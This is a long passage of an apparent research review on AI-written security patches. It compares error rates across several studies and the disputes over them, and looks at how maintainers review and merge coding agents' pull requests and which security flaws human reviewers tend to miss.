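Human reviewers can tell a harmless difference from a real error, and the AI Cyber Challenge produced a good set of patches for them to judge. Security experts had added 63 new vulnerabilities to existing open-source projects, 40 in C and 23 in Java, so there were no published fixes for a model to have been trained on.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed patches for these flaws by hand in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. Claude Code, running the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but 20 of them (38 percent) were wrong. A second comparison agent, MR, got 26 of 57 wrong (46 percent). One faulty patch tightened an XML parser's settings but omitted a critical setting. Others used the length stated in a network packet instead of a length the program had verified.

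The competitors' own systems mostly did better. Shen and colleagues cite a 16 percent error rate for Team Atlanta, which built Atlantis. According to Zhang, Park and colleagues, the more accurate systems tested their patches against several PoCs, fuzzed the patched program or had a language model criticise the patch.

The repair system PatchIsland submitted 42 patches in the final, and the organisers confirmed 31 of them (74 percent) as correct. *PatchIsland* (2026), the paper on the system, reports that 27 of 28 patches were correct for flaws the organisers had planted, but only 4 of 14 for flaws they hadn't intended to include. One of those four repaired a previously unknown vulnerability. Fourteen patches are too few for a firm estimate, but this second group is closer to what maintainers receive, because the flaws weren't designed as tests.

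Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* reports that newer agents have steadily improved on a baseline of 33 correct patches, set by Claude Code on the same 63 flaws. The team ran each agent only once because people had to check every patch by hand.

### 1Password's six complex vulnerabilities

The lowest success rate comes from the 1Password study whose five outcomes appeared earlier, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet sought flaws that were too recent to be in the models' training data and that needed changes in several files, functions or code paths. The six they chose were disclosed between 26 March and 12 May 2026 and affected the Linux kernel, Chrome, the Exim mail server, the ActiveMQ message broker, Spring AI and Google's Gemini CLI.

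GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the patches. The researchers varied how the agent could work, from a single attempt to repeated attempts with feedback to free exploration. They also wrote nine prompts for each flaw, which differed in style and in how accurate and complete their information was. With 20 patches for every combination, this gave

2 models × 6 flaws × 3 ways of working × 9 prompts × 20 = 6,480 patches.

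Four hundred patches were excluded because the model appeared to have looked up the official fix. Both models then graded each remaining patch, and the published results average their grades.

1Password reports that 26.0 percent of the 6,080 patches were fully correct. A further 20.1 percent closed the flaw but wrongly changed something else. The remaining 53.9 percent left the flaw open, added a new one or did both. 1Password's account, as revised on 26 October 2026, puts the fully correct share at 31 percent when the agent has only correct information and 15 percent when the information about the cause or the repair is wrong.

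Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that AI may be a poor use of resources for such flaws. In a passage Wheeler quotes in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, they argue that judging a complex patch often takes as much understanding as writing a correct one. If so, maintainers who have to reject several patches before finding a good one would have saved time by writing the fix themselves.

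### The objections to the 26 percent

Trail of Bits (2026) published the most detailed reply, *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. The firm has an interest in the matter because it runs Patch the Planet with OpenAI, and 1Password's paper criticises patches from that campaign. But it worked from 1Password's published code and data, so others can check its objections.

Two of the nine prompts told the agent to apply the wrong fix, and these account for 22 percent of the data. The average therefore depends on how often the researchers chose to mislead the agent. 1Password replies that its conditions modelled plausible constraints on developers, and real bug reports do sometimes blame the wrong code. The misleading prompts explain only a small part of the low score, because the clean share was at most 31 percent even when the agent had accurate information.

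flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a polemic against the August version of the paper, quotes a much higher fix rate of 65.0 percent with correct guidance, and 15.2 percent with wrong guidance. The 65 percent can't be the clean share for all attempts without a misleading prompt. Those attempts make up 78 percent of the data, so they alone would have produced an overall clean share of 51 percent, almost twice the reported 26. A rate of 31 percent for them and 15 percent for the rest gives about 27 percent overall, which is close to the reported figure. The 65 percent must come from a smaller group of prompts or a looser definition of a fix, and 31 percent is the right figure to compare with the 26.

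Trail of Bits also points out that the agent wasn't allowed to build or run any code in 36 percent of the trials. Both models ran at their default reasoning settings, medium for GPT-5.5 and high for Opus 4.8, although higher settings were available. The code restriction and the default settings probably both lowered the score, but the study didn't measure the effect of the reasoning settings.

In the Trail of Bits trials where agents could run code and weren't told to apply the wrong fix, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86 percent) blocked the supplied proof-of-concept (PoC) exploit. The firm acknowledges that this doesn't show the flaw was completely repaired. Agents in the other studies also blocked most PoCs but still got many patches wrong, so even with an 86 percent blocking rate, the share of fully correct patches could be low. 1Password's instructions may have widened the gap between blocking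 the PoC and fixing the flaw, because agents given a PoC were told to stop once their patch defeated it, while graders also checked other routes to the flaw.

The choice of bugs is a more serious problem for estimating a general error rate. The clean share ranged from 3 percent for one vulnerability to 60 percent for another, and Trail of Bits puts the standard error of the six-bug average at about nine percentage points. If the six were a random sample of complex vulnerabilities, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 3 to 49 percent. But they weren't, and a thousand attempts at each bug reveal very little about any other bug. Wheeler notes that news summaries often didn't mention that the study covered only complex flaws.

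The models' grades for their own patches are also open to doubt. Where people also reviewed a patch, the grades matched the human verdict on all five outcomes only 65.9 percent of the time. The match was closer on whether the patch had closed the original flaw (87.7 percent) than on whether it had introduced new bugs (70.5 percent). Agreement may be higher across the whole set, because the researchers used disagreements between the two models to choose patches for human review.

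The known grading errors go in both directions. In the Linux task, 248 patches repeated a mistake from the kernel's own first fix, and the automated grader caught it in only 24. Counting the other 224 would add 3.7 percentage points to the share of all patches with a new vulnerability. The grader also marked many Chrome patches as clean although they still let the program use memory it had already released. But Trail of Bits found that 8 percent of the ActiveMQ grades penalised a change in behaviour that the fix was supposed to make. Together, these errors make the 26 percent figure less certain but don't show that it is too low.

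*FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) criticizes the scholarship of the FLAWED paper, which cites only 19 sources, describes comments from three industry colleagues as peer review, and claims that little prior work exists while overlooking earlier benchmarks. These are reasons to read the paper with more suspicion, but they don't provide a different error rate.

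In the study, two strong models with default settings often failed to repair six difficult flaws cleanly, even when given accurate information. A maintainer can't use this result to estimate how likely the next AI-written patch is to be wrong.

### Why the rates differ

Human developers also submit incomplete fixes, and Trail of Bits has unusually good records of them. The firm's clients fix the flaws it reports, and its engineers then check the fixes. Of 2,265 first attempts from 2024 to 2026, 283 (12.5 percent) didn't fully resolve the problem. These developers maintained the software themselves, had detailed reports and knew that someone would check their work. The true rate may be higher, because engineers sometimes pointed out a mistake informally before the official check.

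The table shows this alongside the results for AI agents. Where possible, it includes only patches that had passed a first check, because an agent would normally discard the rest.

| Patches | First check | Wrong by the stricter check |
|---|---|---:|
| Codex on PatchBench, 207 | Stops the PoC | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 on 112 bugs, 101 | Stops the PoC | 33% |
| Claude Code on AI Cyber Challenge flaws, 53 | All automatic checks | 38% |
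| MR on AI Cyber Challenge flaws, 57 | All automatic checks | 46% |
| PatchIsland in the contest's final, 42 | Submitted by the system | 26% |
| Two models on six complex flaws, 6,080 | None | 74% |
| Human developers' first fixes, 2,265 | Submitted by the developer | 12.5% |

In the five groups of AI patches that had passed a first check, 26 to 46 percent were wrong. 1Password's rate is higher partly because it includes every attempt, even those that failed to block the exploit. The human figure covers different bugs and counts only fixes that left the reported problem partly unresolved, so comparing it with the AI rates doesn't show that agents make two or three times as many mistakes as people.

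The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. Of Codex's 207 patches on PatchBench, 16 percent are wrong if a patch only has to survive the extra attacks, and 39 percent are wrong if it must also preserve the program's behaviour. A user who cares only about being hacked could reasonably use the lower figure, while a maintainer who has to answer complaints about broken features could use the higher one.

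Error rates can vary more between types of bug than between studies. The same software, PatchIsland, got 1 of 28 patches wrong for planted flaws and 10 of 14 wrong for unintended ones. The quality of the bug report matters too. In *CVE-Bench*, a test of five models on 20 real vulnerabilities, every model did worse when it received the code without a description of the flaw.

Newer models make fewer mistakes. On PatchBench, in the OpenHands framework, 56 percent of the GPT-5 patches that stopped the proof-of-concept exploit failed a later check, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models released since these studies will probably do better still.

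None of the AI patches in the table came from pull requests sent to maintainers. Some campaigns filter their patches before submitting them, which should remove some errors. Google, for example, has an engineer review CodeMender's output. The benchmark rates are probably a better guide to patches from a volunteer who runs an agent once and submits whatever passes the tests.

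## How maintainers decide what to merge

After an agent's patch passes its tests, a maintainer still has to accept it. Maintainers can make two kinds of mistake: rejecting a correct patch or merging an incorrect one. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of incorrect patches that get merged, and a merge is strong evidence of correctness only if that rate is low. Most research on merge decisions doesn't measure this rate because nobody separately checked which patches were correct.

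### Four maintainers judge 296 AI patches

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the closest thing to a controlled experiment on whether maintainers would merge patches that pass automated tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that runs automated tests on patches for 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects.

METR recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them where any patch came from. For each patch, they decided whether to accept it or request changes, and gave their main reason.

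The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, reversing the original decision to merge in about a third of cases. On average, they rated the human patches as 90 percent of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many of the reversals were over finishing touches.

METR corrected for this noise by dividing each model's merge rate by 68 percent. If maintainers would merge 34 percent of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted merge rate is 50 percent. Adjusted merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Even with this correction, maintainers would have declined roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The 68 percent comes from only 47 human patches, though, so it is uncertain by about 13 points in either direction, which makes the adjusted gap uncertain too.

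Maintainers gave three main kinds of reasons for rejecting patches: the patch didn't resolve the issue or contained bugs, it broke other code, or it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. How common each kind was varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more basic faults in its test-passing patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 later improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models. These reasons differ greatly in importance for a security patch, because the tidiness of a fix doesn't determine whether it fully closes the vulnerability.

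Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to security patches. METR didn't select the issues for security, and the fixes were small, with human patches changing about 17 lines on average. The maintainers worked without *continuous integration*, the automatic builds and tests that normally run on every pull request (PR). METR told them the patches had passed tests and asked them to overlook any missing tests. The agents had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to feedback. The newest model tested was from autumn 2025, and current models may do better.

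The experiment mainly measures how often maintainers reject patches that pass tests, not how often they accept wrong ones. If a maintainer accepted a patch that left a second way to reach the bug, METR would have counted the patch as a success.

METR also ran a side check on 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the benchmark's tests. Maintainers accepted a patch for only one of those issues, and METR took this to mean that the tests had rejected a valid patch. The result suggests that maintainers rarely accept errors that tests catch, but it doesn't show how often they accept errors that tests miss, which are the ones that matter here. To measure that, researchers have to give reviewers code with known vulnerabilities, as some separate experiments have done.

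### How much review agent pull requests get

Outside experiments, researchers have to rely on the records that reviews leave on GitHub. Most of the 2026 studies use AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 PRs by five coding agents. They usually work with a subset of 33,596 PRs from projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark). Nearly all of these PRs date from 2025. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's Codex wrote 65 percent of the subset and that a single project, mochi, received 8,913 of the PRs. An average over the whole subset can therefore mostly reflect the practices of a few projects.

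In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review of any kind for 61.4 percent of agent PRs. They also compared agent and human PRs within projects that had both.

| Recorded review | Agent PRs, all projects | Agent PRs, shared projects | Human PRs, shared projects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By AI agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
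| Some human participation | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the shared projects, people took part in reviewing agent-written PRs about as often as human-written ones. The 61.4 percent therefore probably reflects which projects use agents heavily more than how maintainers treat a patch they know an agent wrote.

The records also don't reliably show what people did. If a maintainer reads a patch carefully and merges it without comment, it is counted as unreviewed. People can also comment without checking the patch. In the shared projects, 26 percent of human comments on agent PRs were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with 2 percent on human PRs. Duma and colleagues' category for direct human review also includes remarks as brief as "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

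*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports an improvement in more recent data from a different collection of projects, followed over time. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent PRs had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14 percent, the usual level for human PRs.

But in the same data, the developer who had set the agent to work was the only person to examine 40.1 percent of agent PRs, compared with 21.5 percent for human PRs. Agent PRs get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Definitions also matter when comparing studies of human PRs. Agarwal and colleagues put the share merged without human review at about 14 percent, while Duma and colleagues looked at all human PRs, merged or not, and found no recorded human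 participation in 69 percent.

### Who merges and who decides

A merge is a second opinion only if someone other than the submitter makes the decision. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, a 2026 comparison of developer and agent PRs, reports that the submitting account also did the merging in 77.5 percent of merged agent PRs and 57.6 percent of merged human ones. Many of these PRs must therefore come from people who use an agent on their own project, where they already have the authority to merge. A campaign that sends patches to other people's projects can't merge them itself, so its merges are more likely to reflect an outside judgement.

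In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) reconstructed the history of 29,585 agent PRs to see who started and who completed each one. Human accounts made nearly all the merges. Yet 76.5 percent of the PRs from OpenAI's tools went straight from initial development to merging or closing, with no recorded review phase. The figure was 37.6 percent for Claude Code and 34.6 percent for Cursor.

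When software merges a patch, the log records which account ran the merge but not who made the decision. With *auto-merge*, GitHub merges a PR as soon as it meets the project's requirements. The merge still reflects a human judgement about the patch if those requirements include approval from a second maintainer, but if they include only passing tests, it shows only that the patch passed them. Chung and Hassan distinguish *endorsement*, a person's clear acceptance of a particular change, from *accountability* for the code afterwards, so a team can be accountable for a patch that nobody endorsed.

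### How security patches fare

Siddiq and colleagues searched the AIDev subset for words such as "vulnerability" and "password", read all 2,598 matches, and kept the 1,293 PRs whose main purpose was security. Maintainers merged 61.5 percent of the 1,130 they had decided on, compared with 77.3 percent of other agent PRs. For direct fixes to vulnerabilities, the rate was 53.9 percent, the lowest of any type of security change.

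Maintainers also took longer over security PRs. The median security PR closed after 3.9 hours, compared with about seven minutes for other PRs. Security PRs also received more comments, averaging 2.5 against 1.0 for the rest.

Siddiq and colleagues interpret this as closer scrutiny of security changes, but much of the difference in merge rates comes from PR size. They measured size by the length of the PR's description, the only measure available for every PR.

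| Length of description | Security PRs merged | Other agent PRs merged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% of 125 | 84.6% of 10,175 |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% of 153 | 84.1% of 11,220 |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% of 852 | 60.2% of 8,759 |
| All | 61.5% of 1,130 | 77.3% of 30,154 |

Three quarters of the security PRs had long descriptions, compared with 29 percent of the others. If maintainers had merged security PRs at the same rate as other PRs with descriptions of similar length, they would have merged about 66 percent. Description length accounts for roughly 11 points of the 16-point gap in merge rates between the two groups, and security content and all other factors account for the remaining 5 or so.

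In the same projects, maintainers merged a larger share of PRs written by humans, accepting 79.2 percent of their security PRs and 83.5 percent of their other PRs. The gap between the two rates was much smaller than for agents. But this comparison doesn't adjust for PR size, and the maintainers may have known the human authors better.

There are also large differences between agents behind the averages. Maintainers merged 86.6 percent of Codex's security PRs and 49.6 percent of those from GitHub's Copilot. The median time to a decision on Codex's vulnerability fixes was under six minutes. The developer may have studied the change before opening the PR, which the timestamps wouldn't show, but someone seeing the patch for the first time could hardly trace every path to a flaw that quickly.

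An agent's merge rate on one kind of work also doesn't reliably predict its rate on another. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates the chance that an agent's PR of any kind is merged at 84.3 percent for Claude, 73.5 percent for Codex and 43 percent for Devin, after adjusting for differences between projects and periods. But in Siddiq and colleagues' security data, Codex had a higher merge rate than Claude Code, at 86.6 percent compared with 58.6 percent.

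Siddiq and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the information available when a security PR was opened, whether it would be rejected. The most accurate model used the title and description and was right 71 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for always guessing "merged". Much of the decision evidently depends on other things, such as the code, the reviewer's expertise and how much the project trusts the submitter.

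### Why maintainers turn patches down

A low merge rate would be reassuring if maintainers were mostly rejecting wrong patches. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues checked whether they were in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) by reading the discussions, test results and later changes for 353 rejected agent PRs from projects with at least 500 stars.

The researchers found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7 percent of cases, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2 percent had closed for workflow reasons: the PR duplicated other work, had been replaced by a different change, or had gone inactive. The researchers could find no reason for the remaining 33.1 percent, so the true share of agent failures could be anywhere from 36 to 69 percent.

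*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an earlier hand-labelled study that traced most rejections to reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicate work, and failing builds or tests. Another study found that most rejected pull requests had closed without any comments on the code.

Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged PRs. In 79.1 percent, they saw no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or changed the code before the merge. The agent acted on reviewers' feedback in 7.7 percent, and reviewers made changes themselves in another 7.7 percent. The other 5.5 percent were unclear. When reviewers stepped in, they commonly dealt with missing tests, problems in the test setup or the project's conventions, and less often corrected what the code did.

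A merge without revisions could mean that the patch was right the first time or that nobody looked closely. Reviewers were visibly involved in 29 of 49 merged Copilot PRs but only 1 of 167 merged Codex PRs. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) also cites a study of 1,210 merged bug-fix PRs, which found that a merge is a weak indicator of the quality of the resulting code.

### The evidence a patch brings with it

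Maintainers often have to decide whether a PR is worth reviewing before they can judge whether it is correct. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with code-review experience in 31 countries. Few considered AI authorship alone a reason to reject a PR. They were more willing to review an AI-written PR if it was limited in scope, explained its reasoning in terms of the project, and came with checks beyond the automatic tests. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code after the merge.

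Rahman and colleagues call this *reviewability* and distinguish it from correctness. For a security patch, the two can differ greatly. A contributor could submit a short, well-explained patch and answer every question within the hour, yet still have missed the second function that reads colours. Of the qualities on the reviewers' list, the extra checks bear most directly on whether the flaw is gone.

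The best attempt to measure how often agent PRs include such checks ran into trouble. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) used a language model and fixed rules to look for evidence that someone had verified each change, comparing 1,454 agent PRs with human PRs of similar size from the same projects. Dautovi and Wu expected the agents' evidence to have more gaps, but the tool found fewer, by 3 to 13 percentage points depending on the type of evidence.

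This result doesn't establish that agents check their work more thoroughly. Dautovi and Wu had decided in advance that the tool needed to agree with human labels at least 80 percent of the time, but it agreed between 4 and 60 percent of the time. The two people who labelled the reference cases also often disagreed with each other. Agent PRs tended to differ in presentation, for example in how often they linked to an issue. Adjusting for presentation, size and included tests shrank the gaps by 34 to 60 percent. Even the tool's most objective rule counted an existing test file with a matching name as evidence, whether or not it ran the changed code.

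### What workload does to a merge

The number of patches awaiting review affects the decision on each one. According to a paper for the ACM's Technology Policy Council, which Zorz (2026) covers in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, AI may come to write better code, but people still have to assess the added volume.

Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 blog posts, articles and online discussions to work out how that pressure might change reviews. Developers describe skimming when there is too much to read, and checking polished code less closely because it looks professional. They also find it harder to judge a change when no human author can explain what it was meant to do. The paper presents these effects as hypotheses to test, since the material records what developers believe. All three would make it easier for a wrong patch to get through, especially a short,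 tidy fix that blocks only one attack.

Overload can also lead maintainers to reject more contributions. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 projects in which the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18 percent lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how individual reviewers change over time. The study covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent PRs. The share of reviews that were approvals rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4 percent in the last tenth. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent over the same span. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half.

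Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing workload explain this better than well-founded trust. They argue that reviewers who had learned to trust the agents would approve more patches but inspect them just as closely. Approval rates for human PRs in the same projects fell during the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

The drop in comments is weaker evidence of habit than it seems, because even a reviewer who reads every line will find less to comment on in a better patch. The agents were updated during the seven-month study, and Yu and colleagues did not measure how good the agents' code was. To tell habit from justified trust, someone would have to check whether patches approved later contained more mistakes than earlier ones.

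## What human reviewers miss in security-relevant code

A project's records can't show how many flaws its reviewers missed, because nobody has a full list of the flaws in the code. METR's maintainers faced the same problem with patches that passed their tests. Other researchers have solved it by giving reviewers code with known flaws that resemble honest mistakes and counting how many reviewers notice them.

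In 2013, one team hired 30 developers to search a small web application by hand for security flaws. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, and no developer found all seven. More experienced developers didn't reliably do better. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so reviewers may differ partly in how readily they report suspected flaws. A maintainer who reports them more readily will send back more incorrect patches, but also more correct ones.

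### Two flaws with the same cause

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, mostly software developers, to review about 140 lines of new Java code for managing employees' holidays. The researchers didn't mention that the study was about security. Each person received one of two versions of the code, both of which used outside input without checking it.

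One version contained a textbook example of *SQL injection*. The program built a database query by joining fixed text to an employee number supplied by the user, so an attacker could enter text that changed what the query did. The other version accepted a whole number without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number. The picture library makes the same kind of mistake when it uses the number of colours given in a file without checking it.

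Of the 80 people who reviewed the code with SQL injection, 52 (65 percent) reported it. Only 14 of the other 66 (21 percent) reported the missing limit. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. This time, 13 more people found the SQL injection and seven more found the missing limit. Even then, 45 of the 66 had not found the missing limit in the 145 lines of code.

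Eight of the 45 said they had mistaken an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability. Among all participants, however, people who found the ordinary bug were not clearly more or less likely to find the vulnerability.

### Telling reviewers to look for security problems

Many participants said they had been checking whether the code worked or was well written, and hadn't thought about attackers. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) therefore tested whether telling reviewers to look for security problems would help. Their 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java code that registered users for a web service.

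The code had two planted flaws. When a certain database error occurred, it logged the user's email address and unencrypted password. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. Besides the instruction, some participants received a security checklist, either a general one with 22 items or one with seven items chosen to fit this code.

| What reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
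|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No security instruction | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Instruction | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Instruction and general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The instruction roughly tripled the share of reviewers who found the MD5 flaw. It raised the share who found the logged password about fifteenfold, though that figure is very uncertain because only one person without the instruction found the flaw. Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made reviewers eight times as likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure compares odds (the ratio of finds to misses) rather than shares of reviewers.

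The checklists added no statistically significant benefit, even when every item was relevant. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of 10 percentage points, so it doesn't show that checklists are useless. The participants' comments suggest that the benefit might be small because a checklist can remind reviewers to ask a question but doesn't give them the knowledge to answer it. Some who missed the MD5 problem had considered the choice of method and thought it was a good one.

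Neither experiment reports how many false alarms reviewers raised, so the instruction may have led them to object to correct code more often as well as to find more flaws.

A maintainer who opens a security patch already knows that it concerns security, so the reviewers who received the instruction are the better comparison. Even so, 54 percent of those who received only the instruction missed the logged password, and 39 percent missed the use of MD5. Both flaws were visible in the code, and two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both.

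A maintainer may also have a narrower focus than these participants, who were told to look for any security problem, because a vulnerability report directs the maintainer to a particular one. This focus should help the maintainer judge whether the patch fixes the reported case, but it may help less with noticing a different flaw that the patch adds.

### What reviewers caught and missed in Chromium OS

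Code review does catch security flaws in real projects. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) found 413 vulnerable changes among 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects. But this count doesn't give a detection rate, because it leaves out flaws that no reviewer mentioned.

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, collected code reviews that caught security flaws and reviews that missed them. The reviews came from Chromium OS, the open-source project behind the operating system on Google's Chromebook laptops. They searched 404,878 reviews for comments containing security-related words, read the likely ones, and confirmed 516 in which someone had caught a flaw. To find the misses, they took 239 security flaws that the project had later fixed, identified the changes that had introduced them, and found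 374 reviews that had let those changes through.

The table gives the results for seven of the 15 types of flaw in the study.

| Type of flaw | Caught in review | Missed in review | Share caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 | 100% |
| Memory or another resource not properly released | 71 | 4 | 95% |
| Wrong calculation, such as a buffer size | 65 | 17 | 79% |
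| Access beyond the limits of a memory buffer | 42 | 16 | 72% |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 | 12% |
| Missing or faulty input check | 9 | 72 | 11% |
| Use of a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 | 5% |

These shares do not measure how likely a reviewer is to catch each type of flaw, because the researchers collected the catches and the misses separately. The ratio of catches to misses therefore depends partly on how they searched. Their search terms included "race", "overflow", "leak" and the names of some dangerous functions, so the search may have turned up more catches of some types than others.

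The search terms probably don't explain the widest gaps, though. They also included "dangling", a common word for a reference to memory the program has already released, yet the researchers found only three catches in the last row of the table. A reviewer may need to read only one function to notice that it fails to release memory, but has to know what other functions did earlier to notice that it uses memory already released.

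Paul and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own reading of the cases. Reviewers tended to catch flaws visible in a few lines of code and to miss those they could find only by running the program or understanding much more of it.

This matters for patches that add a new flaw, such as the double free in the image library. The new line looks like proper memory cleanup. A reviewer would see the danger only by reading the calling program's error handling, which the patch doesn't change.

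The study also found that the odds of reviewers catching a flaw were 4.55 times as high for bug fixes as for other changes. Paul and colleagues think reviewers may be more cautious with bug fixes. This is encouraging for security patches, but the finding concerns flaws that a change introduces, so it doesn't show that reviewers are good at noticing when a fix leaves part of the old vulnerability open.

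Reviewers were also less likely to catch a flaw when the change touched more directories, the strongest predictor in the study. AI-written security patches are often small, so reviewers should be more likely to catch their flaws, but a patch can be small because it is incomplete. For example, a correct fix for the animated picture format has to change two functions, and a patch that changes only one gives the reviewer less to read.

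### Why a second path is hard to see

In the two experiments led by Braz, the code shown to reviewers contained everything they needed to find the flaws. A typical incomplete fix is harder to judge because the evidence may be in a file that the patch doesn't change. Someone reviewing the one-function fix for the picture library sees a sensible, correctly written new check in the function named in the report. The animated format's function doesn't appear among the changed lines.

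Review tools encourage this narrow view. Paul and colleagues describe how these tools often show the old and new versions side by side and highlight the differences. Reviewers probably focus on those differences, but none of these studies measured how often they also read unchanged code. The evidence that they overlook it is indirect and comes mainly from the Chromium OS flaws that required wider context to spot.

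Missing code may also be harder to notice than bad code, although the 2021 experiment supports this less directly than it appears to. Both versions lacked a check on outside input, but the SQL injection left a familiar pattern, a query joined from pieces of text, while the missing limit left ordinary-looking arithmetic. Braz and colleagues attribute the gap in detection to people's familiarity with the attack. But the suspicious code was also easier to see in the SQL injection, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

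Either explanation suggests that reviewers will have trouble spotting incomplete fixes. To find a missing check in a second function, a reviewer has to ask something the patch doesn't prompt, such as where else the program reads a colour count, and then search for the answer. Knowing the familiar attack helps little, because the patch already stops it.

A reviewer is more likely to catch a wrong colour limit, because that error is in the changed line. Even so, only 76 of the 146 participants in the 2021 experiment found the planted ordinary bug, which was also an error in handling an extreme case.

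### Experience helps less than familiarity

In the 2021 experiment, years of professional experience made no statistically significant difference to reviewers' performance once the researchers accounted for other factors. People who reviewed code more often did better, as did those who said they thought about vulnerabilities while writing code. In the 2022 experiment, neither years of experience nor frequency of reviewing had a clear effect, and considering vulnerabilities while coding helped only with the logged password.

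Chromium OS reviewers who had taken part in more reviews overall were slightly less likely to catch a security flaw. Paul and colleagues suggest that these reviewers may have been tired or hurried, or that spotting such flaws takes skills that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach. They may also have received harder changes, so the result doesn't show that doing more reviews makes people worse at catching flaws.

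Familiarity with the particular code seems to help more. Reviewers were more likely to catch flaws when they had taken part in a larger share of the file's earlier reviews, or when they and the author had often reviewed each other's work. Adding reviewers had no measurable effect. This makes sense if several people read the same changed lines and none knows about the second function.

Maintainers reviewing AI-written patches still know their own code, but they don't know an agent's habits as well as those of a colleague whose work they have reviewed for years. They can learn a model's typical mistakes, but an update may change those mistakes.

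### Reviewing code written by AI

People who work with AI-written code don't always look for security problems in it. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports that in 14 coding sessions, only two participants caught security issues that their instructions hadn't mentioned. One saw that the program accepted the user ID sent with a request without checking it, so anyone could edit another person's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were further security concerns, and it raised a kind of attack the participant hadn't considered. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still contained vulnerabilities.

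These participants were developing software with an AI assistant, so their behaviour may differ from that of a maintainer deciding whether to merge a stranger's patch. Labelling code as AI-written can make reviewers more attentive. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated, showing the same part with the label to some participants and without it to others.

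Reviewers looked at labelled code for longer. The largest increase was 60 percent, or about 15 seconds, in one 25-line section. But their eyes jumped about the same distance between points, which Khojah and colleagues take to mean that the reviewers read no more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't measure how many each person found. Looking longer might still help, since Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs.

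Twelve of the 32 reviewers said they used different criteria for the labelled code. Those who trusted AI more tended to check style and consistency, while those who trusted it less tended to check the logic. A maintainer who trusts an agent could therefore spend the review on style and consistency instead of checking whether the patch removes the vulnerability.

Another earlier study that Khojah and colleagues cite found that reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written the patch. This is risky when the tests only repeat evidence the agent has already used.

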